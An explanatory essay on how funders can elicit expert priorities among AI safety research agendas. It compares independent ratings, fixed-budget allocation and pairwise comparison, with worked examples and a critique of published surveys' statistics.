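# Eliciting alignment research priorities: budget allocation, pairwise comparison and ratings

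## The decision and the three ways of asking about it

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. It includes many agendas, which are lines of research that a funder can pay for as a unit. One example is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. No funder can pay for every agenda at the scale its advocates would like, so funders ask researchers which ones deserve the money. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgments from people in a form that can be combined.

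The form of the question can change the answer. When a researcher scores five agendas one at a time, the scores may imply a different division of the money from the one the researcher would choose if asked to divide it directly, even if their opinions stay the same.

### Who has to decide

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, made more than 150 million dollars of technical AI safety grants that year. This figure is from *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for prospective junior grantmakers on the site of the MATS training programme. The junior grantmakers' duties include writing up possible projects under the headings of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interviewing outside experts as they do so. In its 2025 open call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy offered roughly 40 million dollars over five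 months for a list of research areas that its staff had drawn up with technical advisers. Choosing the areas for such a list requires a judgment about priorities before anyone has read an application.

Government institutes face the same choice when they select proposals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund to which companies, charities and other governments also contribute. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff narrowed these to 101 by assessing each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. These criteria help to judge individual proposals, but not to decide how to divide money between fields such as learning theory and economics,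 both of which are in the portfolio. AISI had promised a second round for the summer, which could have adjusted the balance, but according to AISI's *The Alignment Project* it is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AI companies have limited staff and computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Someone then has to divide that 6 percent among safety research agendas.

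A manufacturer can use prices to decide what to make. Safety research has few prices to go by, because much of its value lies in preventing harm, and the people it protects include strangers and competitors who never paid for it. The market does reward some of the work. Customers hesitate to adopt unreliable AI agents, for example, so making agents reliable is profitable. But this incentive favours research that leads to a product, and it is weak even where the methods exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that researchers had foreseen some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone failed to prevent them. In some areas, companies have an incentive to avoid the research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can gain from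 understating what its model can do, which is a reason to expect companies to spend too little on finding hidden capabilities.

Track records are not much more helpful, because the gravest harms have not occurred and nobody can count how many of them each agenda has prevented. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts by the Delphi method (respondents answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between), found more disagreement over risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical base rates to calibrate a guess. Progress on a benchmark shows up sooner, but laboratory tests are still poor predictors of real use. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a funder without better guidance may follow the most visible labs and the prevailing style of research. That leaves expert judgment, which has its own faults. For example,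 experts may be unable to agree even on the odds, a condition known as deep uncertainty.

### Lists of priorities and rankings of them

Experts have already written down many of their judgments, mostly as lists. The most prominent is the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 edition, which was published in July after a two-day meeting in May. The drafters started with research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, sent the text to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds to identify points of broad agreement. They grouped the research into four areas: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, the control of systems after deployment, and societal resilience, which was not a separate area in the 2025 edition.

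The executive summary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* marks a few priorities as critical in light of the past year: misuse incidents, the safety of models whose parameters anyone can download, and evaluation and control methods for systems that resist oversight. A note for policymakers lists the directions that experts judge most urgent under seven headings, from cyber misuse to loss of control. Neither list is ranked or weighted, and neither divides up the money. The contributors acknowledge in the conclusion that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the report's objectives. O'Brien and colleagues had counted the 2025 edition among several good overviews of the field that do not attempt to rank research directions.

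This is because a hundred people can sign a list as long as it includes everyone's subject, whereas a ranking puts somebody's subject last. A funder can't divide a budget using a list on which everything is a priority, but can use it as a source of options. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, took much of their catalogue of 105 research sub-areas from an earlier overview, then asked 53 specialists to score the ones they knew.

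### Three formats

Take an imaginary foundation with 20 million dollars to give to five agendas:

- interpretability;
- scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise AI systems on work too hard or too voluminous for people to check directly;
- dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into a network;
- alignment theory, mathematical and conceptual work on what it would take for a system to pursue the goals its makers intended;
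- robustness, the effort to make models behave well when inputs are unusual or hostile.

The foundation can put its question to researchers in three formats.

In an independent rating, the respondent scores each agenda on its own scale, and any number of agendas can score high. The question might be, "How important is interpretability, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)?" The respondent then answers the same question about the other four agendas.

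In forced budget allocation, respondents divide a fixed sum among the options, so giving more to one leaves less for the others: "Divide 20 million dollars among these five agendas. Your amounts must add up to 20 million." The sum can be in points instead of dollars. The method is also called point allocation or constant sum.

In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two agendas and picks one: "Which would you rather fund with the next million dollars, interpretability or robustness?" In a more demanding version, the respondent also estimates how many times more valuable the better one is. Five agendas make ten pairs, which take a few minutes to compare, but the 105 sub-areas of O'Brien and colleagues would make 5,460, more than any respondent would complete.

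The formats differ in which judgments they let a respondent avoid. A respondent who likes every agenda can rate all five at 5 and never face a trade-off. Dividing a budget forces respondents to make trade-offs and decide how large they should be. Choosing between two agendas forces a preference but doesn't show its strength, since someone who thinks one agenda is slightly better gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a hundred times better.

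### What the question is about

The question "How important is interpretability?" is vague in any format, because a respondent could have at least four different quantities in mind.

Importance, strictly speaking, is how much good solving the problem would do. O'Brien and colleagues measured it by asking respondents how far they agreed that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. They defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than 10 billion dollars of economic impact. Respondents had to assume the challenges would be resolved, so a problem that no amount of money could solve may still deserve the top score.

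Tractability is how much progress the money would buy. The matching statement in the same survey was that about 10 million dollars of additional investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Answers apply only to that sum and period, so a hardware programme that needs ten times the money will look intractable. O'Brien and colleagues found eight sub-areas that respondents thought highly important but not tractable on this scale. The widest gap was for access control and interface hardening, which scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, though only four people rated it.

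An agenda's ideal share is the fraction of all funders' combined spending that it ought to receive. It does not depend on what they fund today.

The value of the next dollar, or marginal value, is the good that one more dollar would do on top of what an agenda already receives. A foundation with 20 million dollars normally needs to know this, since it is adding to a field in which a single philanthropic team gave more than 150 million in a year. Marginal value can rank agendas very differently from the ideal share. Suppose a researcher thinks one agenda should have 30 percent of all spending and another 5 percent. If the first already has 35 percent and the second only 1 percent, the researcher can consistently give the next dollar to the second, because an extra dollar usually does less good the more an agenda already has.

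The format of a question and the quantity it measures are separate choices. A foundation can collect ratings of the value of the next dollar, or pairwise comparisons of importance. It can also choose a good format and still measure the wrong quantity. Respondents asked to "divide 20 million dollars" may split it the way they think the whole field's funding should be split, and so give a large share to an agenda that other funders have already filled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, asked how severe risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who is responsible for them, but not whether anything could be done about them at reasonable cost. The paper notes this omission and describes its ranking as one of "perceived danger". A funder who used that ranking to set spending priorities would be assuming that the most severe risks are also the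 best ones to spend money on, which the experts were not asked to judge.

One and the same project can come first on one quantity and last on another. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, scored 68 possible projects for protecting AI systems and for managing AI's effect on cybersecurity. Participants in a workshop of 14 experts rated importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to fit the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. Seven further experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers themselves counted the existing efforts aimed at it. They combined the three like this:

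cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" counts the new project. If three efforts are under way and nobody knows which is best, a fourth's expected credit is a quarter of the value. The result is a rough proxy for what one more project would add.

Gekker and colleagues tabulate 20 of the projects in full. Of these, a public hub of AI security resources has the highest cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, and the lowest importance, at 8.75. Confidential computing, which protects a model's parameters and code inside secure hardware while the model runs, is fourth on importance at 42.73 and last on cost-effectiveness at 0.02. The formula implies that effort multiplied by crowding is a little under 4 for the hub and around 2,000 for confidential computing, a difference far too large for a fivefold advantage in importance to offset. The contrast somewhat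 exaggerates how much the two measures diverge, because projects got into the table by ranking near the top on one measure or the other, which favours lopsided cases. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems did well on both measures, so the two need not conflict.

### One respondent, two portfolios

At the imaginary foundation, one respondent answers in all three formats. She rates the agendas 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3, in the order listed above, and gives them 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent of the money. In the ten pairwise comparisons, she always prefers the agenda listed higher.

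The foundation might turn the ratings into a portfolio by dividing each one by their total, 21, and allocating the money in those proportions.

| Agenda | Rating | Share from ratings | Amount from ratings | Share from budget question | Amount from budget question | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 24% | $4.76m | 40% | $8m | 4 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 24% | $4.76m | 30% | $6m | 3 |
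| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 4 | 19% | $3.81m | 20% | $4m | 2 |
| Alignment theory | 4 | 19% | $3.81m | 10% | $2m | 1 |
| Robustness | 3 | 14% | $2.86m | 0% | $0 | 0 |

The two portfolios allocate about $4.7 million of the $20 million differently. Robustness researchers get $2.86 million under one and nothing under the other.

The respondent's answers are consistent. She thinks robustness matters somewhat, hence the 3, but that the other four agendas are better uses of this particular money. The problem is the rescaling, which treats each rating point as worth a fixed amount of money, something she never agreed to. On a scale from 1 to 5, this rule can never give one agenda more than five times what another gets, or give any agenda nothing. With the conversion that Gekker and colleagues used, the same ratings become 100, 100, 10, 10 and 1, and the shares are roughly 45, 45, 4.5, 4.5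 and 0.5 percent.

Her comparisons show how she ranks the agendas but not how much money she would give each, so they do not settle the matter in favour of the budget. She picked interpretability four times out of ten, scalable oversight three times, and so on down to zero, and these proportions match her budget shares only by coincidence. A colleague who ranked the agendas in the same order but wanted 90 percent of the money for interpretability would have made the same ten choices. To get amounts from comparisons, the foundation would have to ask how many times better one agenda is than another, or fit a statistical model to the choices of many respondents who do not all agree.

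## Asking for independent ratings

Ratings work better than any other format for long lists, which is why funders ask for them. Given a hundred agendas, a respondent can rate the six she knows and skip the rest, and each answer takes seconds. But one researcher's 5 is hard to compare with another's 4, and funders can only turn the ratings into a budget by using a rule that the respondents did not choose.

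### Running the exercise

The organisers first write the list. How finely they divide it matters, because each entry gets a single score. O'Brien and colleagues split interpretability into several sub-areas. Scores ranged from 10.9 out of 25, for tracing individual features and circuits inside a model, to 17.5, for checking that interpretability methods work. If the imaginary foundation asks about "interpretability" as a whole, respondents will probably have different mixtures of these sub-areas in mind. Outside advice improves a list but doesn't make it complete. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts on theirs, and respondents still proposed 16 more directions.

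A usable question specifies the quantity to be rated, the sum of money and the period, and defines each point on the scale. The foundation might ask how much an extra million dollars for robustness would achieve over two years, on top of what other funders already spend. The question should also offer "don't know" as an answer. Otherwise, people with no opinion will pick the midpoint and move the average towards 3.

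The organisers then decide who rates what. At Gekker and colleagues' workshop, all 14 participants could score all 68 projects. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to pick the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then showed them only the sub-areas in those categories. The workshop method lets the same people score every project, including projects some of them can only guess about. Asking specialists gets better-informed answers, but a different group scores each part of the list.

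The last step is to combine the scores, usually by averaging them for each option. If respondents rate two quantities, such as importance and tractability, researchers can multiply the averages into one score or publish them side by side.

### The survey of 105 sub-areas

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written key publications in the listed sub-areas. Fifty-three of them, about one in ten, took part between December 2024 and March 2025. For each sub-area they assessed, they rated their agreement with the statements on importance and tractability quoted earlier, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey collected 546 assessments, about ten per respondent but only five per sub-area.

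The researchers dropped 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question. They ranked the other 76 by a "promise" score:

promise = average importance × average tractability

Research on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of a possible 25. Evaluations of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons came second, and evaluations of deception and scheming third. By the researchers' count, nine of the top fifteen entries concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. Theories of why deep learning works came last.

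The 29 missing sub-areas include everything the survey listed under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. They are missing because too few people rated them, not because respondents judged them unpromising. The sub-area on testing whether AI can automate AI research was left out for the same reason, although the other three sub-areas in its category all made the top ten.

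The table of the fifteen "most promising" sub-areas also doesn't match its stated criterion. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as limited to sub-areas that average at least 4.0 on both questions. Exactly fifteen sub-areas qualify, but the table omits two of them, on communication protocols and on aligning AI with a plurality of values. In their place it includes two that score below 4.0 on tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models (3.5). The table seems to simply list the fifteen highest scores. The sub-area on reasoning also appears in a table of important problems that respondents thought less tractable. A funder who wants work that is strong on both counts should use the full results.

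### Three people at the top

The winning score comes from three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings that average 4.25. If one of the three people who rated importance had answered 3 ("neutral") instead, average importance would have fallen to 4.33 and the score to 18.4, putting the sub-area in sixth place. If that person had skipped the question, the sub-area would not have been ranked at all, because two ratings are too few to count.

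The other high rankings are not much more reliable. Eight of the fifteen sub-areas in the table have four or fewer ratings on each question. Among the top five, only the monitoring of AI agents has more, with nine. Extreme averages are also more likely with few raters, since three people are more likely than sixteen to all give a 5 by chance. Ranking by average score therefore tends to put options with few ratings at the top and bottom. In this survey, the two sub-areas with a perfect 5.00 for importance and the two with the lowest average, 2.00, had three importance ratings each.

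This also affects the survey's broader findings. O'Brien and colleagues cite three branches of deep-learning theory near the bottom of the list as evidence that respondents preferred practical work to theory, but only three people rated each branch. Other items on the list, such as embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains it) and formal verification, are closer to the imaginary foundation's alignment theory. Ten to twelve people rated each of these, and the scores were between 8.0 and 13.1, so there is better evidence that respondents had a low opinion of them.

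An average rating can hide disagreement. Work on building AI systems whose safety can be proved averaged 3.92 for importance, close to "agree", but had the highest combined variance of any sub-area. Seven people gave tracing features and circuits an average of 3.43, and the published variance is possible only if at least two of them gave it a 5 and at least one gave it a 1. A funder who likes long shots might choose a project that divides specialists like this over one they all find mediocre.

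### Generous and severe raters

Some people give a 5 to anything worthwhile, and others save it for the one or two best things they have seen. These differences do a lot of harm when specialists rate only their own fields, because a field with generous raters scores higher than an equally promising field with strict ones. They do little harm when everyone rates everything, since a generous rater raises the scores of all the options together.

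Suppose two researchers answer the foundation's questions. The first gives 5 to interpretability and 5 to dangerous-capability evaluations. The second gives 3 to evaluations and 3 to robustness. The average scores are 5 for interpretability, 4 for evaluations and 3 for robustness. But the first researcher scored evaluations, the only agenda they both rated, two points higher than the second did. If the first always scores two points higher, the second's 3 for robustness is equivalent to a 5 from the first, so the three agendas are tied and the gaps between the averages come entirely from the raters. The foundation could not have found this out if the researchers had not both rated evaluations.

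O'Brien and colleagues report that every sub-area in the multi-agent interactions category finished in the top 30, and read this as a sign of growing concern about systems in which many AIs interact. Three of these sub-areas each have seven importance ratings, presumably from mostly the same people, because respondents chose whole categories. The high rankings could therefore reflect either concern among a few specialists or their tendency to rate generously. Researchers may also favour their own field, which would raise the ratings too.

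### What a 5 can't show

A ceiling effect occurs when options that differ in value all get scores near the top of the scale. In the survey, 40 of the 76 ranked sub-areas average 4.0 or more for importance. Respondents could give one sub-area a high score without lowering another, and they were rating fields they had chosen to work in. Both facts weaken what O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal, that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one direction both important and tractable.

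Adding more points to the scale would not fully solve this, because respondents rate only how far they agree that the benefit would be significant. A researcher who considers a one-tenth cut in risk significant would answer "strongly agree" both for an agenda they are certain would achieve that and for one they are certain would cut the risk by half. An agenda with a one-in-three chance of removing most of the risk may get "disagree", since it probably won't work. The scale measures confidence that the benefit passes some threshold, but a funder needs to know how large the benefit is. The word "measurable" in the tractability question may also have favoured research that produces measurements. That would help to explain why evaluations did so well, though the survey provides no way to test it.

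Multiplying the two averages adds another problem. The answers are ordinal (they have an order but no fixed distances between them), and the number attached to each label is a convention. Numbering the labels from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 changes some of the ranking, even though the answers are the same. With labels starting at 1, research on the limits of reasoning in language models scores 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50 and ranks above research on evaluation methods, which scores 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40. With labels starting at 0, the scores become 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.06, so evaluation methods rank higher. Starting at 0 penalizes sub-areas with uneven averages more, because a low average on one question then reduces the product by a larger fraction.

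Multiplying quantities makes sense when they have a true zero. If solving a problem would remove 10 percent of the risk, and a grant would solve a fifth of the problem, the grant would remove 2 percent of the risk. Agreement scores don't have these units, so a promise score of 20 isn't evidence that a sub-area deserves twice as much money as one that scores 10.

### More or less than what?

Respondents can also rate how much the resources for a priority should change. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future) polled people who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The main question was whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

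The highest average, +0.78, went to the risk of a group of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more or much more spent on it. Work on making the future go well, beyond avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the traditional core of the field, averaged −0.14.

One critic thought this last result unsurprising, since the question has two readings. Some respondents may have taken it to be about growth and voted for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed pie, in which more for one risk has to mean less for another. Two members of the foundation's panel could answer like this while agreeing completely:

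| Agenda | Reads it as growth | Reads it as a fixed pie |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +2 | +1 |
| Scalable oversight | +1 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | +1 | 0 |
| Alignment theory | +1 | 0 |
| Robustness | 0 | −1 |

Each number in the first column is one more than the number in the second. A funder therefore can't tell from a mean of −0.14 whether respondents wanted cuts, since zero meant different things to different people. Subtracting each respondent's average from their answers would remove this difference, but also any real belief that the whole field should grow. Another respondent gave a third reading, saying that all the issues deserved much more support and that the scores mainly reflected which were most neglected.

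The organisers also asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Respondents who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The overall average hides this disagreement, which is real unless people with long timelines happened to read the question about resources differently.

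The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15 percent of the 58 people who answered. The limit of three keeps generous respondents from choosing many more sub-fields than severe ones. But it also hides how respondents would have ranked the rest, so technical research might have been fourth on most people's lists or last. Respondents may also have left it out because it already gets a lot of money, so the result is not a reason to cut its funding.

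### Scales with anchors

An anchored scale ties each level to an external reference point. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, experts judged 24 risks on five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, with descriptions for ten kinds of harm. A "substantial" harm, for instance, meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of 1 to 100 million dollars. A "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

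The experts did not pick a level. They spread 100 percentage points across all five, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world that takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Someone who expects a risk to be either trivial or disastrous can say so in this format, where a single rating would have forced a misleading 3. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

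| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

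The five risks have similar average severity ratings, but their probabilities of catastrophe differ more. On average, experts rated false information nearly as severe as dangerous capabilities, though they thought it much less likely to end in catastrophe. A funder who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would treat the two differently. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, but the intervals still overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

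Anchors have their own flaws. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars, but left the top of the level below at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion falls between the two levels. They also doubt that the anchors are equally severe across kinds of harm, since lasting worldwide authoritarian rule may be worse than a million deaths. These choices affect the study's headline results. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes. In the paper, the researchers call 10 percent a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it.

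As in the survey of sub-areas, specialists rated only the risks they knew, but the study also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may have seemed more salient, or that the severity scale missed something experts cared about. Since both the raters and the question changed, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

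### One vote in the security rankings

Gekker and colleagues, from the research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, anchored their scale by converting the ratings to fit their scoring guide. A 5 counts as 100 and a 4 as only 10. This deals with the ceiling but makes the ranking depend almost entirely on who gave a 5.

Readers can work out the votes from the published averages and standard deviations. The project ranked most important, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, averaged 46.89. Only one set of votes produces that figure: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Confidential computing, in fourth place, had four 5s and seven 4s, which puts it ahead on the original scale, by 4.36 to 4.00. The converted order is the right one to use if the best projects really are ten times as valuable as the merely good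 ones, but it is misleading if participants used 5 more loosely than the guide intended.

The conversion also worsens the problem of small samples. The project ranked tenth for importance, on proving that an AI system cannot take certain dangerous actions, had ten votes. If one person had changed a 4 to a 5, its average would have risen by nine points and it would have ranked fourth. The hub of security resources tops the cost-effectiveness list because of a single 5. Its other eleven votes were one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1. If the 5 had been a 4, its average importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to 0.33, well outside the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and they print a measure of disagreement next to each score.

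Publishing separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness was a good decision. Before the researchers merged overlapping projects, only the auditing protocols made the top ten of both lists. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundational work, such as shared resources and incident response practices, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small foundation and a government ministry could each choose a sensible programme from these lists more easily than from a single combined ranking.

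### Repairs

The easiest fix to the questionnaire is to state the baseline. When Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, they asked what share of the effective altruism community's resources should go to AI safety, and told respondents to assume that the current share was 30 percent. This gave everyone the same starting point, though answers still ranged from about 20 to about 100 percent. The summit's question could have specified whether the total was fixed.

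Another is to limit how many top scores each respondent can give. Justen and colleagues also asked which groups of people the field should do more to reach, and requested that respondents answer "much more" for no more than four. Nineteen of the 54 experts they contacted replied. A limit makes respondents choose among their favourites without having to put a figure on everything else. The foundation's respondent rated both interpretability and scalable oversight at 5. If she could give only one 5, she would have to show which she preferred. The limit should be high enough for people to keep to it honestly. With a limit of one, someone who believes that three agendas are equally outstanding would have to mark two of them down.

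Differences in generosity need some planning before the survey goes out. A rater-effect model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = value of the option + generosity of the rater + random error

A computer can estimate the first two terms together, as in the example of the two researchers, but only if enough raters rate some of the same agendas. The simplest way to ensure this is to have everyone rate the same two or three agendas in addition to their own specialities. More elaborate models also allow for people who use a wider or narrower range of the scale. No model can detect a researcher who is generous only towards her own field, because her high ratings would look the same if the field deserved them.

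Small samples call for shrinkage, which pulls each average towards the average of all options, and pulls harder when there are few ratings:

adjusted average = (n × the option's average + k × the overall average) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings and k sets the strength of the pull. Statisticians usually estimate k from the data, by comparing how much raters disagree about one option with how much the options really differ. Taking k as 4 for illustration, and overall averages of 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability, the top six sub-areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues change places:

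| Sub-area | Importance ratings | Published score | Published rank | Adjusted score | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting emergent abilities | 3 | 21.25 | 1 | 16.8 | 3 |
| CBRN evaluations | 3 | 20.22 | 2 | 16.2 | 8 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4 | 20.19 | 3 | 16.7 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.70 | 4 | 17.7 | 1 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4 | 19.13 | 5 | 16.2 | 9 |
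| Detecting latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 6 | 17.5 | 2 |

Monitoring AI agents moves into first place because nine people rated it almost as highly as three people rated the original winner. But shrinkage will also make an exceptional agenda look more ordinary than it is if only three specialists know about it. A funder can guard against this by asking more people to rate any option that has a high score from only a few ratings.

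Finally, the organisers can publish a range of plausible ranks for each option. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of raters at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking, thousands of times. This fails for an option with three identical ratings, because every draw gives the same average and the uncertainty appears to be zero. The range can be wide even for options with many ratings. The detection of latent capabilities had sixteen raters on both questions, more than any other sub-area, and they agreed unusually well. A rough calculation from the published variances, treating the two questions as independent, still gives its score a 95 percent interval of about 17.0 to 20.2. With all the other scores held fixed, that runs from third place to sixteenth, so a funder with money for five sub-areas could not tell from these ratings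 whether to include it.

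## Asking people to divide a fixed budget

A funder who wants answers in amounts of money can ask each respondent to hypothetically divide the foundation's 20 million dollars, so that giving more to interpretability means giving less to something else. The answers are already budgets and need no conversion rule. However, people divide the money differently, sometimes very differently, depending on how the organisers wrote the list of options.

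### Setting up the exercise

Organisers can ask respondents to divide either money or points. Money is usually better for a funder, because respondents can think about what 2 million dollars, for example, would buy in alignment theory. Points are suitable when the budget isn't known yet, though some respondents will treat them as ratings of importance.

The sum should be what the foundation intends to spend, since the best way to divide 2 million dollars may be very different from the best way to divide 20 million. The question also needs a period and a baseline, as in "This foundation will spend 20 million dollars over two years, on top of what other funders spend. Divide it among these agendas." Mentioning other funders makes clear that the question is about marginal value, not ideal shares.

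The instructions should say that respondents can give an agenda nothing, because they may assume that any agenda on the list deserves some money. A "keep in reserve" line lets them say that the last 5 million would do more good next year. Without that line, a respondent who admires only two agendas has to overfund them or pay for work she thinks is poor.

Some agendas also have a smallest useful grant. A hardware project may achieve nothing with 200,000 dollars, while the same amount could support a theorist. The organisers can require each allocation to be either zero or at least a stated minimum, but they then have to check the combined budget too, because averaging can produce amounts below that minimum. If one respondent in ten gives robustness 2 million dollars and the others give it nothing, the average is only 200,000 dollars.

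People can find it hard to make their figures add up to the total. In two experiments described below, participants filled in percentages by hand, and the researchers excluded 27 of the 261 because their figures did not add up to 100. A running total on the screen prevents this.

Organisers usually combine the answers by averaging the amounts for each budget line. These averages always add up to the budget, whereas medians generally don't. But averages hide how each person divided the money, so the organisers should publish the individual answers too, without names if necessary.

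Budget allocation is impractical for very long lists. Dividing $20 million among the 105 sub-areas listed by O'Brien and colleagues averages about $190,000 each, and respondents would have to consider all 105 at once, including those they know nothing about.

### Why force a choice

Ratings let respondents call everything important, and many did in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Dividing a fixed budget prevents this. It also removes the difference between generous and severe raters, because everyone allocates the same total. Respondents still differ in how much they concentrate the money, and they can exaggerate their preferences by giving everything to their own field.

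Budgets also record amounts, which plain choices between two agendas don't. The foundation's respondent divided the money 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A funder can show its board an average of such budgets, and board members can debate whether 4 million dollars is too much for evaluations, which is more useful than debating whether evaluations deserve a rating of 4.

### What 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 could mean

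A funder that only wants to know how each respondent would spend this sum can use the budgets as given. To reuse the answers for a different sum or list of options, it needs a theory of how respondents divide a budget. Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, reviewed the theories that psychologists, marketing researchers and health economists have relied on, often without stating them. In the formulas below, q is the amount an option receives, V is its value to the respondent, and j and k are any two options.

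The most cautious interpretation of an answer uses only the order in which it ranks the research areas. The respondent prefers interpretability to scalable oversight, oversight to evaluations, and so on down to robustness. This discards the amounts, which were the reason for asking people to divide a budget.

A second theory takes differences in money as differences in value:

q_j − q_k = V_j − V_k

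The respondent's four gaps are all 10 points, so interpretability beats robustness by four times as much as each agenda beats the next. The funder still can't say that interpretability is twice as valuable as evaluations, because the scale has no natural zero. This is how health economists usually analyse divisions of donor livers or treatment budgets between groups of patients.

A third theory takes ratios:

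q_j ÷ q_k = V_j ÷ V_k

Now interpretability is twice as valuable as evaluations and four times as valuable as alignment theory. But the comparison with robustness requires dividing by zero. Taken literally, the answer means robustness is worthless, although the same respondent rated it 3 out of 5. Analysts often work with the logarithm of the ratio, which is also undefined at zero. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio then depends on the number chosen. Alignment theory is ten times as valuable as robustness with 1 percent, and a hundred times as valuable with 0.1 percent.

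A theory closely related to the ratio theory treats each share as a probability. If the respondent gives interpretability 40 percent, she thinks it has a 40 percent chance of proving the best option once she learns what she doesn't yet know. Her answer would then be a forecast, which a funder could accept without wanting to spend money in the same proportions.

Collewet and Koster add a fourth theory, in which the respondent is solving a small optimisation problem. She wants the most valuable set of grants she can get from a total of Q, and each further dollar for the same agenda adds less than the one before. In one version she maximises

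the sum over all options of (q_j × V_j − ½ × q_j²)

subject to the amounts adding up to Q. With J options, the solution is

q_k = V_k − (sum of all V_j − Q) ÷ J

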